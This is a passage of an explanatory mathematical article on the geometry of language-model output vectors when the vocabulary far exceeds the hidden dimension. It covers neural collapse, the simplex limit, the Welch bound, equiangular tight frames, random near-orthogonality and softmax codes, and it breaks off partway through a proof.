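# The geometry of a language model's output layer when the vocabulary far exceeds the hidden dimension

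## What is neural collapse, and why can a vocabulary not follow it?

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are mostly common words and word fragments, and the model's vocabulary is the full set of V tokens it can output, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. The model turns the text so far into a single list of d numbers, called the context vector. The hidden dimension d is usually no more than a few thousand. The last step, the output layer, compares the context vector with V stored vectors, one for each token, and converts the comparisons into probabilities. These V output vectors therefore share a space with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. Researchers study which arrangements of the vectors are possible in such a space and which ones training tends to produce.

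Image classifiers, which sort pictures into ten or a thousand classes, are the standard comparison. Their output layer has the same form as a language model's, but they usually have more dimensions than classes. Late in training, their output vectors tend to settle into an arrangement where every pair of classes is equally far apart. A language model's vocabulary has too many tokens for this arrangement to fit in its hidden dimension.

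### From context vector to probability

The output vectors w_j form the rows of a V × d matrix W. For a context vector h, each token j has a score, or logit, equal to the inner product z_j = ⟨w_j, h⟩. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k).

Suppose a model has two dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens, "time", "hill" and "the", with output vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 2). After the words "Once upon a" it computes the context vector (2, 1). The logits are 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually followed, which is 0.17 if that token was "time" and 2.17 if it was "hill". Training adjusts the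 output vectors, and the network that computes the context vectors, to lower the average loss over a very large body of text. For a single example, the loss falls fastest when the context vector moves towards the right token's output vector and away from the probability-weighted average of all the output vectors. This is why output vectors that are easy to tell apart help lower the loss.

Many analyses divide every logit by a temperature τ before the softmax. In the example, τ = 0.5 sharpens the three probabilities to 0.98, 0.02 and 0.002, and τ = 2 flattens them to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

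Only the differences between output vectors affect the model's predictions. Subtracting (1, 1) from all three vectors in the example changes the logits to 0, −2 and −3 but leaves the probabilities the same. The average of all the output vectors therefore has no effect on the predictions, and one can subtract it before looking at angles. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026) uses the freedom to shift all the vectors together to compress output layers.

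### What happens in image classifiers

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three architectures on seven standard image datasets, with equal numbers of training images in every class. They kept training long after the networks had learned to label essentially all the training images correctly. In this terminal phase, the training error is already near zero, but the loss continues to fall because the probability of the right class can still rise toward 1.

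During that phase they saw four regularities develop together, and they named the pattern neural collapse. Within each class, the feature vectors (the classifier's counterpart of context vectors) shrink towards their mean. The class means, measured from the average over all images, become equally long and separated by equal angles that are as wide as possible. The output vectors align with the class means and match them up to a common scale, a property known as self-duality. Finally, the network's decision reduces to picking the class whose mean is nearest to the feature vector.

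Test accuracy mostly improved over the same period, by a median of about 0.35 percentage points. It fell in three of the 21 pairings of dataset and architecture, two of them on ImageNet, the dataset with the most classes. The networks also became more resistant to adversarial images, which carry small changes designed to cause a wrong label. The timing does not establish that the geometry caused either gain.

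### The simplex

The class means form a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF, which is a set of K unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all equal −1/(K−1). The inner product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. For K = 3 the cosine is −1/2, so the angle is 120 degrees and the vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. For K = 4 the cosine is −1/3, so the angle is about 109.5 degrees and the vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, for instance along (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by √3.

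No set of K unit vectors can have a lower average pairwise inner product than the simplex. The squared length of the vectors' sum equals K, from each vector's inner product with itself, plus the K(K−1) inner products between different vectors. Since a squared length cannot be negative, the average inner product between different vectors is at least −1/(K−1), with equality exactly when the vectors sum to zero. In the simplex, every pair has this minimum value.

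Subtracting the mean from any set of K vectors makes them sum to zero. If the resulting vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine is −1/(K−1) however irregular the arrangement, so this average cannot show that a trained model contains a simplex. Abrahao (2026) makes this point in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and withdraws earlier claims that relied on the average. Evidence for a simplex has to come from the spread of the individual cosines, which Papyan and colleagues measured and found to shrink towards zero during training.

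### Why d dimensions hold at most d + 1 vectors

Write the K vectors of a simplex ETF as the columns of a matrix M, which has d rows. The K × K table of all their inner products is G = MᵀM. It has 1 on the diagonal and −1/(K−1) everywhere else, which one can also write as

G = K/(K−1) · (I − J/K),

where I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of all ones. Multiply G by the vector of all ones and the result is zero. Multiply it by any vector whose entries sum to zero and the J term drops out, so G only stretches that vector by K/(K−1). The vectors whose entries sum to zero make up a space of K−1 dimensions. The rank of G, the number of independent directions that survive multiplication, is therefore exactly K−1.

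But M has only d rows, so its rank is at most d, and so is the rank of MᵀM. Hence K−1 ≤ d, or K ≤ d+1. For example, a regular simplex can have at most three vertices in the plane (a triangle) and four in three-dimensional space (a tetrahedron).

No other common angle works either. If every pair of K distinct unit vectors has the same inner product c, their Gram matrix G multiplies every zero-sum vector by 1−c. Since 1−c is not zero, G has rank at least K−1, and the vectors need at least K−1 dimensions. So when V exceeds d+1, some pairs of tokens must be closer together than others. For example, four unit vectors in the plane cannot all be the same angle apart. In a square, neighbours are 90 degrees apart and opposite corners are 180.

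### How far vocabularies exceed the limit

Image classifiers easily meet the condition. A ResNet, a common type of image network, typically has 512 dimensions for the ten classes of the CIFAR10 dataset and 2,048 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, as Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) note in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*.

Language models fall short of the hidden dimension that neural collapse requires by a factor of thirty or more. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of around 50,000 tokens (Wu and Papyan, 2024, *Linguistic Collapse*) and a hidden dimension of 768 in its smallest version and 1,600 in its largest (Luisto, 2025, *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face.

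OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face. Both have a hidden dimension of 2,880, according to a mirror of the 20b model's files at OneThingAI and, for the 120b model, ApX's *GPT-OSS 120B*. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts 1.16 billion parameters in the 120b model's input and output matrices combined, which matches two matrices of 201,088 by 2,880. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a vocabulary of 262,000 entries and 1,410 million embedding parameters for the 31B version of Gemma 4, or about 5,400 parameters per token.

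| Model | Classes or tokens (V) | Hidden dimension (d) | V/d | Dimensions a simplex needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet on CIFAR10 | 10 | 512 | 0.02 | 9 |
| ResNet on ImageNet | 1,000 | 2,048 | 0.5 | 999 |
| GPT-2, smallest (2019) | about 50,000 | 768 | 65 | about 50,000 |
| GPT-2, largest (2019) | about 50,000 | 1,600 | 31 | about 50,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 128,256 | 4,096 | 31 | 128,255 |
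| gpt-oss-20b and 120b (2025) | 201,088 | 2,880 | 70 | 201,087 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | about 262,000 | about 5,400 | 49 | about 262,000 |

Widening the model until a simplex fits is impractical. The output matrix of Llama 3.1 8B has about 525 million parameters. With a hidden dimension of 128,255 it would have 16.4 billion, twice as many as the whole model has now. The hardware reads the entire matrix for every token it generates, so at the usual 16-bit precision it would read about 33 gigabytes per token instead of about 1. Vocabularies also seem unlikely to shrink to meet the limit, since Kadav and colleagues cite scaling studies in which useful vocabulary size grows with model size.

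### The other conditions that language breaks

A model wide enough for its vocabulary would probably still not collapse the way an image classifier does. Wu and Papyan list four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse, and next-token prediction meets none of them. The number of classes should be small enough for the model's width, the classes should have equally many examples, each input should have one correct label, and training should continue towards zero loss.

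Wu and Papyan trained their models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories in which a token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000. Over half of the sequences open with "Once upon a time", and only about three-quarters of those continue with a comma. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities has an average loss of at least 0.56 at that position (−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25), so no amount of training can bring the loss to zero. Developers also rarely train for more than a few passes over the data.

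Unequal token frequencies and ambiguous contexts each affect the geometry differently, and both effects are separate from the shortage of dimensions. Measurements show that the context vectors do not shrink to points. In 13 of the 14 trained models that Abrahao examined, 79–91% of the variance in hidden states near the output was among contexts followed by the same token, whereas complete collapse would leave no variance there.

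### The unconstrained features model

Most of the theory in this area rests on a deliberate simplification. A deep network computes its feature vectors through many layers, and nobody can solve for the result of training all of them. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed dropping those layers and treating each feature vector as a free variable, which training can place anywhere it likes. What remains is a problem about two sets of vectors. In the form that Zhu and colleagues studied, leaving out a bias term, one chooses all the output vectors w_k and all the feature vectors h_i to minimise

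average cross-entropy loss + (λ/2) Σ ‖w_k‖² + (ρ/2) Σ ‖h_i‖².

The constants λ and ρ set the strength of two penalties on vector length, which stand in for weight decay, the standard penalty on large parameters. Without these penalties the loss would have no minimum, because once the correct class scores highest for every example, lengthening all the vectors always lowers the loss further.

Zhu and colleagues proved that with balanced classes and d ≥ K, every global minimum of this problem is collapsed, meaning that the output vectors form a simplex ETF up to scale and each feature vector is a fixed multiple of its class's output vector. A simplex ETF itself needs only K − 1 dimensions, one fewer than the minimum assumed here. If d > K, there are no other local minima where training could get stuck, because the loss decreases in some direction from every other stationary point. In their experiments,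 a ResNet trained on two small image datasets also collapsed under three quite different optimisation methods.

The model treats feature vectors as free variables, although a real network computes them from its input. Zhu and colleagues defend this simplification on the grounds that modern networks have enough parameters to fit almost anything, and they found that large networks collapse even on randomly assigned labels. This defence is weaker for language, where different tokens can follow the same context. If every occurrence of a context has its own free vector, one "Once upon a time" can sit near the comma's output vector and another near that of a different token, but a real network computes the same vector for both. In this form, the model therefore leaves out ambiguity about the next token, which makes it a better guide to the effect of having too few dimensions than to the behaviour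 of context vectors in a trained language model.

The set-up doesn't require d to be large, so the same problem can be posed for a vocabulary. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which every vector has length 1 and the temperature τ replaces the length penalties. As τ goes to zero, the best output vectors approach a softmax code, an arrangement that maximizes the smallest distance between any vector and a mixture of the others. When V is at most d+1, that arrangement is the simplex.

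## How close to orthogonal can a hundred thousand directions be?

When V exceeds d + 1, the output vectors cannot all be the same angle apart, but they can all be close to perpendicular. The overlap of two output vectors is their inner product after both are scaled to length 1. This equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular. The absolute overlap is the absolute value of this number. At most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another, so in a larger vocabulary some pairs must have nonzero overlap.

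### The Welch bound

In 1974 L. R. Welch published a lower bound on this overlap, for designing communication signals that interfere little with each other. *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (Datta, Howard and Cochran, 2009) derives the bound from two properties of G, the V × V table of all inner products.

The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its trace (the sum of the diagonal) is V. Its rank is at most d, so at most d of its eigenvalues differ from zero. None of them is negative, and they add up to the trace, V. The squares of all the entries of G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues. When d numbers have a fixed sum V, the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal to V/d, and it is then d · (V/d)² = V²/d. The diagonal accounts for V of this total. The other V(V−1) entries are the overlaps, and their squares therefore add up to at least V²/d − V. Dividing by the number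 of entries gives

mean squared overlap ≥ (V − d) / (d(V − 1)).

The largest squared overlap is at least the average squared overlap, so the largest absolute overlap is at least the square root of the right-hand side, which is known as the Welch bound.

For Llama 3.1 8B, with d = 4,096 and V = 128,256, the bound is about 0.0154, which corresponds to an angle of 89.1 degrees. For GPT-2 Small, with d = 768 and V of about 50,000, it is about 0.036, or 88 degrees. Once V is many times d, the bound is close to 1/√d and barely depends on V. Doubling Llama's vocabulary would raise it only from 0.0154 to 0.0155.

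### Tight frames and equiangular tight frames

The mean squared overlap equals its limit exactly when all d eigenvalues are V/d. Mathematicians call such a set of unit vectors a tight frame. Its vectors cover the space evenly, in the sense that the squares of the V inner products ⟨w_j, u⟩ add up to V/d for every unit vector u. Tight frames are easy to find, because minimising the sum of squared overlaps produces one.

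The largest absolute overlap equals the Welch bound only if all the absolute overlaps are also the same, which makes the set an equiangular tight frame. The simplex is one example, and allowing overlaps of both signs makes larger sets possible. The six lines through opposite corners of an icosahedron give six vectors in three dimensions, and every pair has an overlap of +1/√5 or −1/√5. The four corners of a square form a tight frame but not an equiangular one, since some pairs have overlap 0 and others −1.

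A real equiangular tight frame has at most d(d+1)/2 vectors. Each vector w defines a symmetric d × d matrix wwᵀ. The inner product of two such matrices is the square of the vectors' overlap, which is the same number c² < 1 for every pair. The table of these inner products, with 1 on the diagonal and c² elsewhere, has full rank, so the V matrices are linearly independent. Symmetric d × d matrices form a space of d(d+1)/2 dimensions, so V can't exceed that number. The limit is about 8.4 million vectors for d = 4,096 and 295,296 for d = 768, far above either vocabulary.

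A count below the ceiling is no guarantee. Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, list further conditions that come from graph theory. Flip the signs of some vectors so that all have a positive overlap with the last one, remove the last one, and join two of the remaining vectors by an edge whenever their overlap is negative. The resulting graph is so regular that its eigenvalues have to be whole numbers. As a consequence, apart from simplices and frames with V = 2d, the number

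√(d(V − 1)/(V − d)),

which is 1 divided by the Welch bound, must be an odd integer. It is 65.05 for Llama's sizes and 27.9 for GPT-2 Small's, so neither vocabulary can form an equiangular tight frame. Slightly changing Llama's vocabulary would not help. In 4,096 dimensions the number lies between 64 and 67 for every V from about 47,000 up to the ceiling, and it equals 65 only at V ≈ 134,120.2, which is not a whole number of tokens.

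Passing this test does not guarantee that a frame exists. Frames of 76 vectors in 19 dimensions and 96 vectors in 20 dimensions would pass, but Fickus and Mixon report proofs that neither exists. Mathematicians know less about vectors with complex entries, for which the upper bound is d². *The Singer–Zauner gap for equiangular tight frames* (Fickus, Jasper and Mixon, 2026) proved that no complex frame has more than d² − d + 1 but fewer than d² vectors, using an argument from an internal OpenAI model.

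### Random directions

Output vectors that point in random directions, with all directions equally likely, come close to the limit on average. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, its overlap with a second vector is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each coordinate has mean 0 and mean square 1/d. The overlaps therefore have mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.0156 for Llama's dimension. Their mean square, 1/d, is only about 3% above the minimum for Llama's vocabulary size and dimension.

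The worst pair in a random set is much further from the limit. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the angles between random vectors, suitably rescaled, approach a normal distribution as d grows. Large values are rare in a normal distribution, but a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has about 8.2 billion pairs in which they can occur.

A union bound limits the largest value. The probability that one pair has a signed overlap above t is at most exp(−dt²/2). The probability that any pair does is at most the sum over all pairs, about (V²/2) · exp(−dt²/2). This sum falls to 1 at

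t = √(2 ln(V²/2) / d),

and shrinks quickly for larger t. The formula gives 0.106 for Llama's sizes, an angle of 84 degrees, and 0.23 for GPT-2 Small's. These are slight overestimates, because the bound on each pair is generous. The limiting law that Cai and colleagues derive for the largest signed overlap puts its typical value near 0.099 for Llama and 0.22 for GPT-2 Small, and leaves a chance of roughly one in twenty that it exceeds 0.106 in the Llama case. The most negative overlap is about equally large, since the distribution is symmetric.

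### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma and spherical codes

Discussions of language models often explain near-orthogonality by a theorem that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. For any V points in a space of any dimension and a chosen tolerance δ, if d is at least a constant times ln V/δ², some linear map carries the points into d dimensions and multiplies every squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) restates this for inner products, where perpendicular unit vectors still have inner products within 2δ of zero after the map. Applying the theorem to V perpendicular unit vectors, one for each token, gives V nearly perpendicular vectors in d dimensions.

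For a fixed tolerance, the number of directions therefore grows exponentially with d. The random-vector calculation already implies this, but the lemma also covers points that are not perpendicular to begin with, so a vocabulary in which some tokens should be similar can keep those similarities in fewer dimensions.

At the sizes of real models, the lemma guarantees few nearly orthogonal directions. Using the commonly quoted constant of 8, Luisto finds that it guarantees only 13 directions in 768 dimensions when absolute overlaps may be as large as about a third, although 768 exactly perpendicular directions exist there. Guha gets about eight directions at an overlap of 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. These figures are lower bounds, so they don't limit how many directions can fit.

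Upper limits come from the study of spherical codes, which are sets of points on a sphere arranged to make the smallest distance between any two as large as possible, or equivalently, the largest signed overlap as small as possible. The simplest limit compares the area of the sphere with the area reserved for each point. Luisto calculates that this allows 10¹³⁴ directions in 768 dimensions at an absolute overlap of 0.1. This limit is far too loose to be useful, since the same method allows 10¹¹⁶ exactly perpendicular directions when at most 768 can exist.

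A much sharper limit is due to Vladimir Levenshtein. If no signed overlap exceeds a small positive number s, then

V ≤ d(1 − s)(2 + (d + 1)s) / (1 − ds²).

Abdukhalikov, Bannai and Suda (2008), in *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations*, compare this limit with a known arrangement of 64 points in 14 dimensions whose largest signed overlap is 1/7. The limit for that dimension and overlap is 69.6, so at most five more points could fit. Solving the inequality for s shows that a vocabulary of Llama's size must contain a pair with a signed overlap of at least 0.006. For a vocabulary of GPT-2 Small's size, the minimum is 0.029. Both numbers are below the Welch bound because the inequality does not restrict negative overlaps, however large.

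### Better than random

The random value of 0.106 is about seven times the Welch bound of 0.0154. Guha tested how much of this gap an optimiser can close by running 5,000 steps of gradient descent from random unit vectors. The loss was the sum of the absolute overlaps, each raised to a power between 40 and 60 so that the largest dominated. For up to 32,000 vectors and 4,096 dimensions, the largest absolute overlap after optimisation was close to √(1.293 · ln(V/d)/d). Extrapolated to Llama's vocabulary, this formula gives 0.033, about twice the Welch bound. Luisto ran similar simulations on smaller sets and placed 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions with a largest absolute overlap of 0.082, compared with a Welch bound of 0.034.

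An algebraic construction does far better than the fitted formula, which Guha treats as an upper limit on the number of directions a model can use. The formula is better understood as a description of what this optimiser found. Two sets of d perpendicular unit vectors are mutually unbiased if every vector in one set has an absolute overlap of exactly 1/√d with every vector in the other. The two axes and the two diagonals of the plane are an example. Abdukhalikov and colleagues explain that Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes, give d/2 + 1 such sets whenever d is an even power of 2 and at least 16.

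The construction works in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, since 4,096 = 2¹². It gives 2,049 sets with nearly 8.4 million directions in total, and no two directions have an absolute overlap above 1/64, or 0.0156. Guha's formula would give only about 8,900 directions at that overlap. Thirty-two of the sets are enough for Llama's vocabulary, and their largest absolute overlap is within 2% of the Welch bound. The construction does not apply to GPT-2 Small, because its dimension, 768, is not a power of 2.

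| Overlap of V vectors in d dimensions | d = 4,096, V = 128,256 (Llama 3.1 8B) | d = 768, V ≈ 50,000 (GPT-2 Small) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest signed overlap, Levenshtein's lower limit | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| Largest absolute overlap, Welch bound | 0.0154 | 0.036 |
| Largest absolute overlap, Kerdock construction | 0.0156 | does not apply |
| Largest absolute overlap after optimisation, from Guha's formula | 0.033 | 0.084 |
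| Largest signed overlap of random vectors, typical value | 0.099 | 0.22 |
| Largest signed overlap of random vectors, union bound | 0.106 | 0.23 |

The table describes what is geometrically possible at these sizes, but some of the models' actual output vectors overlap much more because their tokens are related.

### What overlap costs a prediction

Suppose all output vectors have the same length and the context vector points along the right token's output vector. Let s now be the logit scale, the context vector's length times an output vector's length. The right token then has logit s, and a wrong token whose overlap with it is x has logit sx. Before the softmax divides by the total, the right token has weight e^s and each wrong token has weight e^(sx).

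If the overlaps are random, x is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and the average of e^(sx) is exp(s²/2d). The wrong tokens together then weigh about V · exp(s²/2d), and the probability of the right token is approximately

p ≈ e^s / (e^s + V · exp(s²/2d)).

At s = 20 with Llama's sizes, the right token has a weight of about 485 million and the wrong tokens have a combined weight of about 134,700, so p is about 0.9997. If the wrong tokens were all exactly perpendicular to the right one, their combined weight would still be 128,256. Random overlap adds only 5% to that, so most of the weight comes from the number of tokens. For GPT-2 Small, overlap adds 30%, but the vocabulary is small enough that p is still higher, at about 0.9999.

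The largest overlap matters even less. A rival with an overlap of 0.106 has a logit of 2.1 and a weight of about 8, which is negligible beside 485 million. Only a rival very close to the right token can lower its probability much by itself. One with an overlap of 0.9 would have a logit of 18 and would lower the probability to 0.88.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) expand the cross-entropy loss in nearly the same setting in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They find that the main part of the loss that depends on model size is proportional to the squared overlaps, and so falls as 1/d. The formula above behaves the same way when s² is much smaller than d, because exp(s²/2d) is then close to 1 + s²/2d.

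The formula also gives a rough idea of how many dimensions a vocabulary needs. The right token outweighs all the wrong ones together if s − s²/2d is greater than ln V. The left side is largest at s = d, where it equals d/2, so the condition can be met only if

d > 2 ln V.

This means about 24 dimensions for Llama's vocabulary and about 22 for GPT-2 Small's. With a few more dimensions, ordinary logit scales are enough. For example, a probability of 0.99 over Llama's vocabulary requires a logit scale of about 19.3 in 64 dimensions and about 16.4 in 4,096.

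This condition is an approximation that assumes random overlaps and a perfectly aligned context vector. Near s = d, the average of e^(sx) also depends on overlaps close to 1, which a random set of this size would almost never contain. A large enough scale can separate any set of distinct unit vectors, even in the plane. But if 128,256 tokens were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbouring vectors would be so close that the scale would have to be about a billion. The calculation also covers only predictions in which one token gets nearly all the probability, and spreading probability over several chosen tokens is harder.

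### Positive and negative overlap

The Welch bound treats overlaps of 0.1 and −0.1 alike, but their effects on a prediction are very different. At s = 20, a wrong token has a weight of about 7.4 if its overlap with the right one is 0.1, 1 if the two are perpendicular, and 0.14 if the overlap is −0.1. If their vectors point in exactly opposite directions, the weight is about two billionths. Softmax therefore penalises only positive overlap, and an opposite vector gets the smallest possible weight, although its absolute overlap of 1 is the worst possible by Welch's measure.

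This makes room for more tokens. Adding the opposite of each vector to any set of directions doubles the set, and the largest signed overlap in the new set is no greater than the largest absolute overlap in the old one. Doing this to d perpendicular vectors gives the orthoplex, which holds 2d tokens without any positive overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest that softmax may encourage models to give even unimportant tokens a nonzero vector, since a vector that overlaps negatively with other tokens interferes less than a zero vector would.

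However, the average overlap can be no lower than −1/(V−1), which is about −0.000008 for Llama's vocabulary. Any substantial negative overlaps must therefore be balanced by positive ones, which add more weight than the negative ones remove. At s = 20, two rivals with overlaps of 0.1 and −0.1 have a combined weight of 7.5, compared with 2 for two perpendicular rivals. As long as the overlaps are small and average about zero, the rivals' total weight therefore still depends on the mean squared overlap, which a tight frame minimises.

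## What arrangement minimises the loss when classes outnumber dimensions?

At the size of a real vocabulary, very many sets of output vectors are nearly perpendicular, and geometry alone does not determine which set has the lowest training loss. Jiang, Qu and colleagues answered this question for a simplified form of training in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023). They used the unconstrained features model, which treats every context vector as a free variable, and assumed that all output and context vectors have length 1, every class has the same number of examples, and the temperature τ goes to zero. Fixed lengths and low temperatures are common in tasks with very many classes. For example, one face-recognition system uses τ = 1/30.

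The resulting pattern is called generalised neural collapse. As in ordinary neural collapse, the context vectors of a class shrink to one point and align with the class's output vector, though proving each property requires extra conditions. But the output vectors form a softmax code instead of a simplex. K is the number of classes, which for a language model is the vocabulary size V.

### From cross-entropy to the closest rival

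Take an example of class k with context vector h. The right class leads a rival class j by the difference between their logits before the division by τ, which is ⟨w_k − w_j, h⟩. In terms of these leads, the cross-entropy loss of the example is

ln(1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−⟨w_k − w_j, h⟩/τ)).

Suppose there are two rivals, and the right class leads them by 0.5 and 0.6. At τ = 1 their terms in the sum are 0.61 and 0.55, so both matter about equally. At τ = 0.01 the terms are e⁻⁵⁰ and e⁻⁶⁰, and the closer rival's term is 22,000 times larger. The same thing happens across examples, where the one with the smallest lead comes to dominate the total loss. At very low temperatures, the best arrangement is therefore the one that makes the smallest lead as large as possible:

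maximise, over all output and context vectors, the smallest value of ⟨w_k − w_j, h⟩ over all examples and all rivals j.

Jiang and colleagues call this the hardmax problem, because a plain maximum replaces the softmax. Their proof takes the logarithm of the total loss and multiplies it by τ. Suppose there are K classes with n examples each, the smallest lead is m, and the right class always scores at least as high as every rival. The result then lies between −m − τ ln K and −m + τ ln(nK(K−1)). Both error terms vanish as τ goes to zero, so the arrangements with the lowest cross-entropy approach solutions of the hardmax problem. They also checked this numerically for seven vectors in three dimensions.

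### From the closest rival to the softmax code

When the output vectors are fixed, the best context vector for class k depends on the convex hull of the other classes' output vectors. This hull is the set of all weighted averages of those vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

Let m be any weighted average of the other output vectors. Class k's lead over its closest rival can't exceed its average lead over all rivals with the same weights, which is ⟨w_k − m, h⟩. Since h has length 1, this is at most the distance from w_k to m. The bound is tightest when m is the point nearest to w_k in the convex hull of the other output vectors. Pointing h from this m towards w_k achieves the bound, because every other output vector then lies on or beyond the plane through m perpendicular to h, so none has a higher logit than m. The largest possible lead for class k is therefore the distance from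 w_k to the hull, called the one-vs-rest margin of class k.

A softmax code is an arrangement of output vectors that makes the smallest one-vs-rest margin as large as possible. Jiang and colleagues proved that the output vectors in every solution of the hardmax problem form a softmax code, and that any softmax code becomes a solution when paired with suitable context vectors.

The best context vector for a class can point in a different direction from the class's output vector. Suppose that in the plane w_k points at 0 degrees, its two neighbours point at −30 and 50 degrees, and all other vectors lie further round the circle. A context vector at 0 degrees gives w_k a lead of 1 − cos 30°, or 0.13, over the closer neighbour. A context vector at 10 degrees, halfway between the neighbours, gives w_k a lead of cos 10° − cos 40°, or 0.22, over both, which is the largest lead possible.

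### The plane

In two dimensions, the softmax code is a regular polygon for every K. If the angular gaps on either side of a vector add up to less than 4π/K, its margin is smaller than the polygon's, so in the softmax code each such sum is at least 4π/K. The K sums count every gap twice and therefore total 4π, so each is exactly 4π/K. Two unequal gaps with the same sum would also reduce the margin, so all the gaps are equal.

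The point of the hull closest to a corner of the polygon is the midpoint between its two neighbours. That midpoint lies at a distance of cos(2π/K) from the centre, so the margin is

1 − cos(2π/K).

The distance from a vector to the line between its two neighbours falls from 1 for K = 4 to 0.00197 for K = 100, a factor of about 500. The distance between neighbouring vectors, 2 sin(π/K), shrinks much less, from 1.41 to 0.063.

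The margin better indicates how large a logit scale the classes need. With classes at the corners of a regular polygon, giving the right class a probability of 0.99 takes a logit scale 1/τ of about 5.3 for four classes and about 2,700 for a hundred. The smallest margin of any set of unit vectors is at most the smallest pairwise distance and at least half the square of that distance. For regular polygons with four or more corners, it equals the lower bound.

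### Rattlers and self-duality

A spherical code makes the smallest distance between any two vectors as large as possible, and finding one is called the Tammes problem. A softmax code maximises the smallest distance from any vector to a mixture of the others. If every context vector points along its class's output vector, class k leads rival j by 1 − ⟨w_j, w_k⟩. The hardmax problem is then to make the largest inner product between two output vectors as small as possible, which is the Tammes problem.

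This links the two kinds of code to self-duality, the alignment of output vectors with class means. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues also requires that neither kind of code contain a rattler. In a softmax code, a rattler is a vector whose margin exceeds the smallest in the arrangement, and in a spherical code it is a vector with no neighbour at the minimum distance. The name comes from packing problems, where a loose ball can rattle in its gap. A rattler's context vectors can spread out a little without reducing the smallest lead, so the hardmax problem does not force them to a single point.

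If there are no rattlers, every solution of the hardmax problem is self-dual exactly when the softmax codes and the spherical codes are the same arrangements. Jiang and colleagues proved that they are the same in the plane and for K up to d + 1, and they conjecture that this holds in general. In the conference version of the same title, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report that a numerical check found no exception among the cases with d up to 100 in a table by Henry Cohn and Abhinav Kumar. One of those cases is the icosahedron, whose 12 corners in three dimensions have a largest overlap of 1/√5. The nearest mixture to each corner is the centre of its five neighbours, so every margin is 1 − 1/√5, or about 0.55. The arrangements in the table are unusually symmetric, though, so the check provides little evidence about irregular ones.

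Most known spherical codes have no rattlers. Jiang and colleagues count them in 31 of 182 combinations of d and K. Their total excludes the plane and all cases with K ≤ 2d, where there are none. For softmax codes with K > 2d, they suggest only that rattlers may also be rare.

### Up to twice as many classes as dimensions

When K is at most d + 1, the softmax code is the simplex. For each vector w_k, the nearest mixture of the others is their average, −w_k/(K−1), so the margin is K/(K−1). Lu and Steinerberger (2020), in *Neural Collapse with Cross-Entropy Loss*, proved that the simplex has the lowest cross-entropy at any temperature, not only in the zero-temperature limit. Their proof uses the fact that the average of several exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so for a given average logit among the rivals, the loss is lowest when all rivals have the same logit. Applying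 the same kind of inequality across examples leaves the simplex as the only solution.

When K ≥ d + 2, no arrangement has a smallest margin above 1. Let v be the point nearest the origin in the convex hull of all the output vectors. By Carathéodory's theorem, v is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of the vectors, so there is at least one vector w_k for which v lies in the hull of the others. Because v is the nearest point to the origin, ⟨w_k, v⟩ is at least ‖v‖², and the squared distance from w_k to v is at most 1 − ‖v‖². The margin of w_k is therefore at most 1. In 4,096 dimensions, going from 4,097 tokens to 4,098 lowers the best possible margin only from 1.0002 to 1.

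Alcala and colleagues found all the softmax codes for K between d + 2 and 2d, which they call the orthoplex regime. The margin reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when no two vectors have a positive overlap. The "if" direction has a short proof. When no overlap is positive, all the vectors other than w_k lie in the half-space on the far side of the plane through the origin perpendicular to w_k. The distance from w_k to that half-space is 1, so the margin is at least 1.

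The converse relies on Johann Radon's theorem that any d + 2 or more points in d dimensions can form two groups whose convex hulls intersect. The argument then depends on whether the hulls meet at the origin:

- If they meet only away from the origin, let v be the nearest common point. Some vector w_j has an inner product of at least ‖v‖² with v, and v also lies in the hull of the group that does not contain w_j. The distance from w_j to v is then less than 1, by the same calculation as before.
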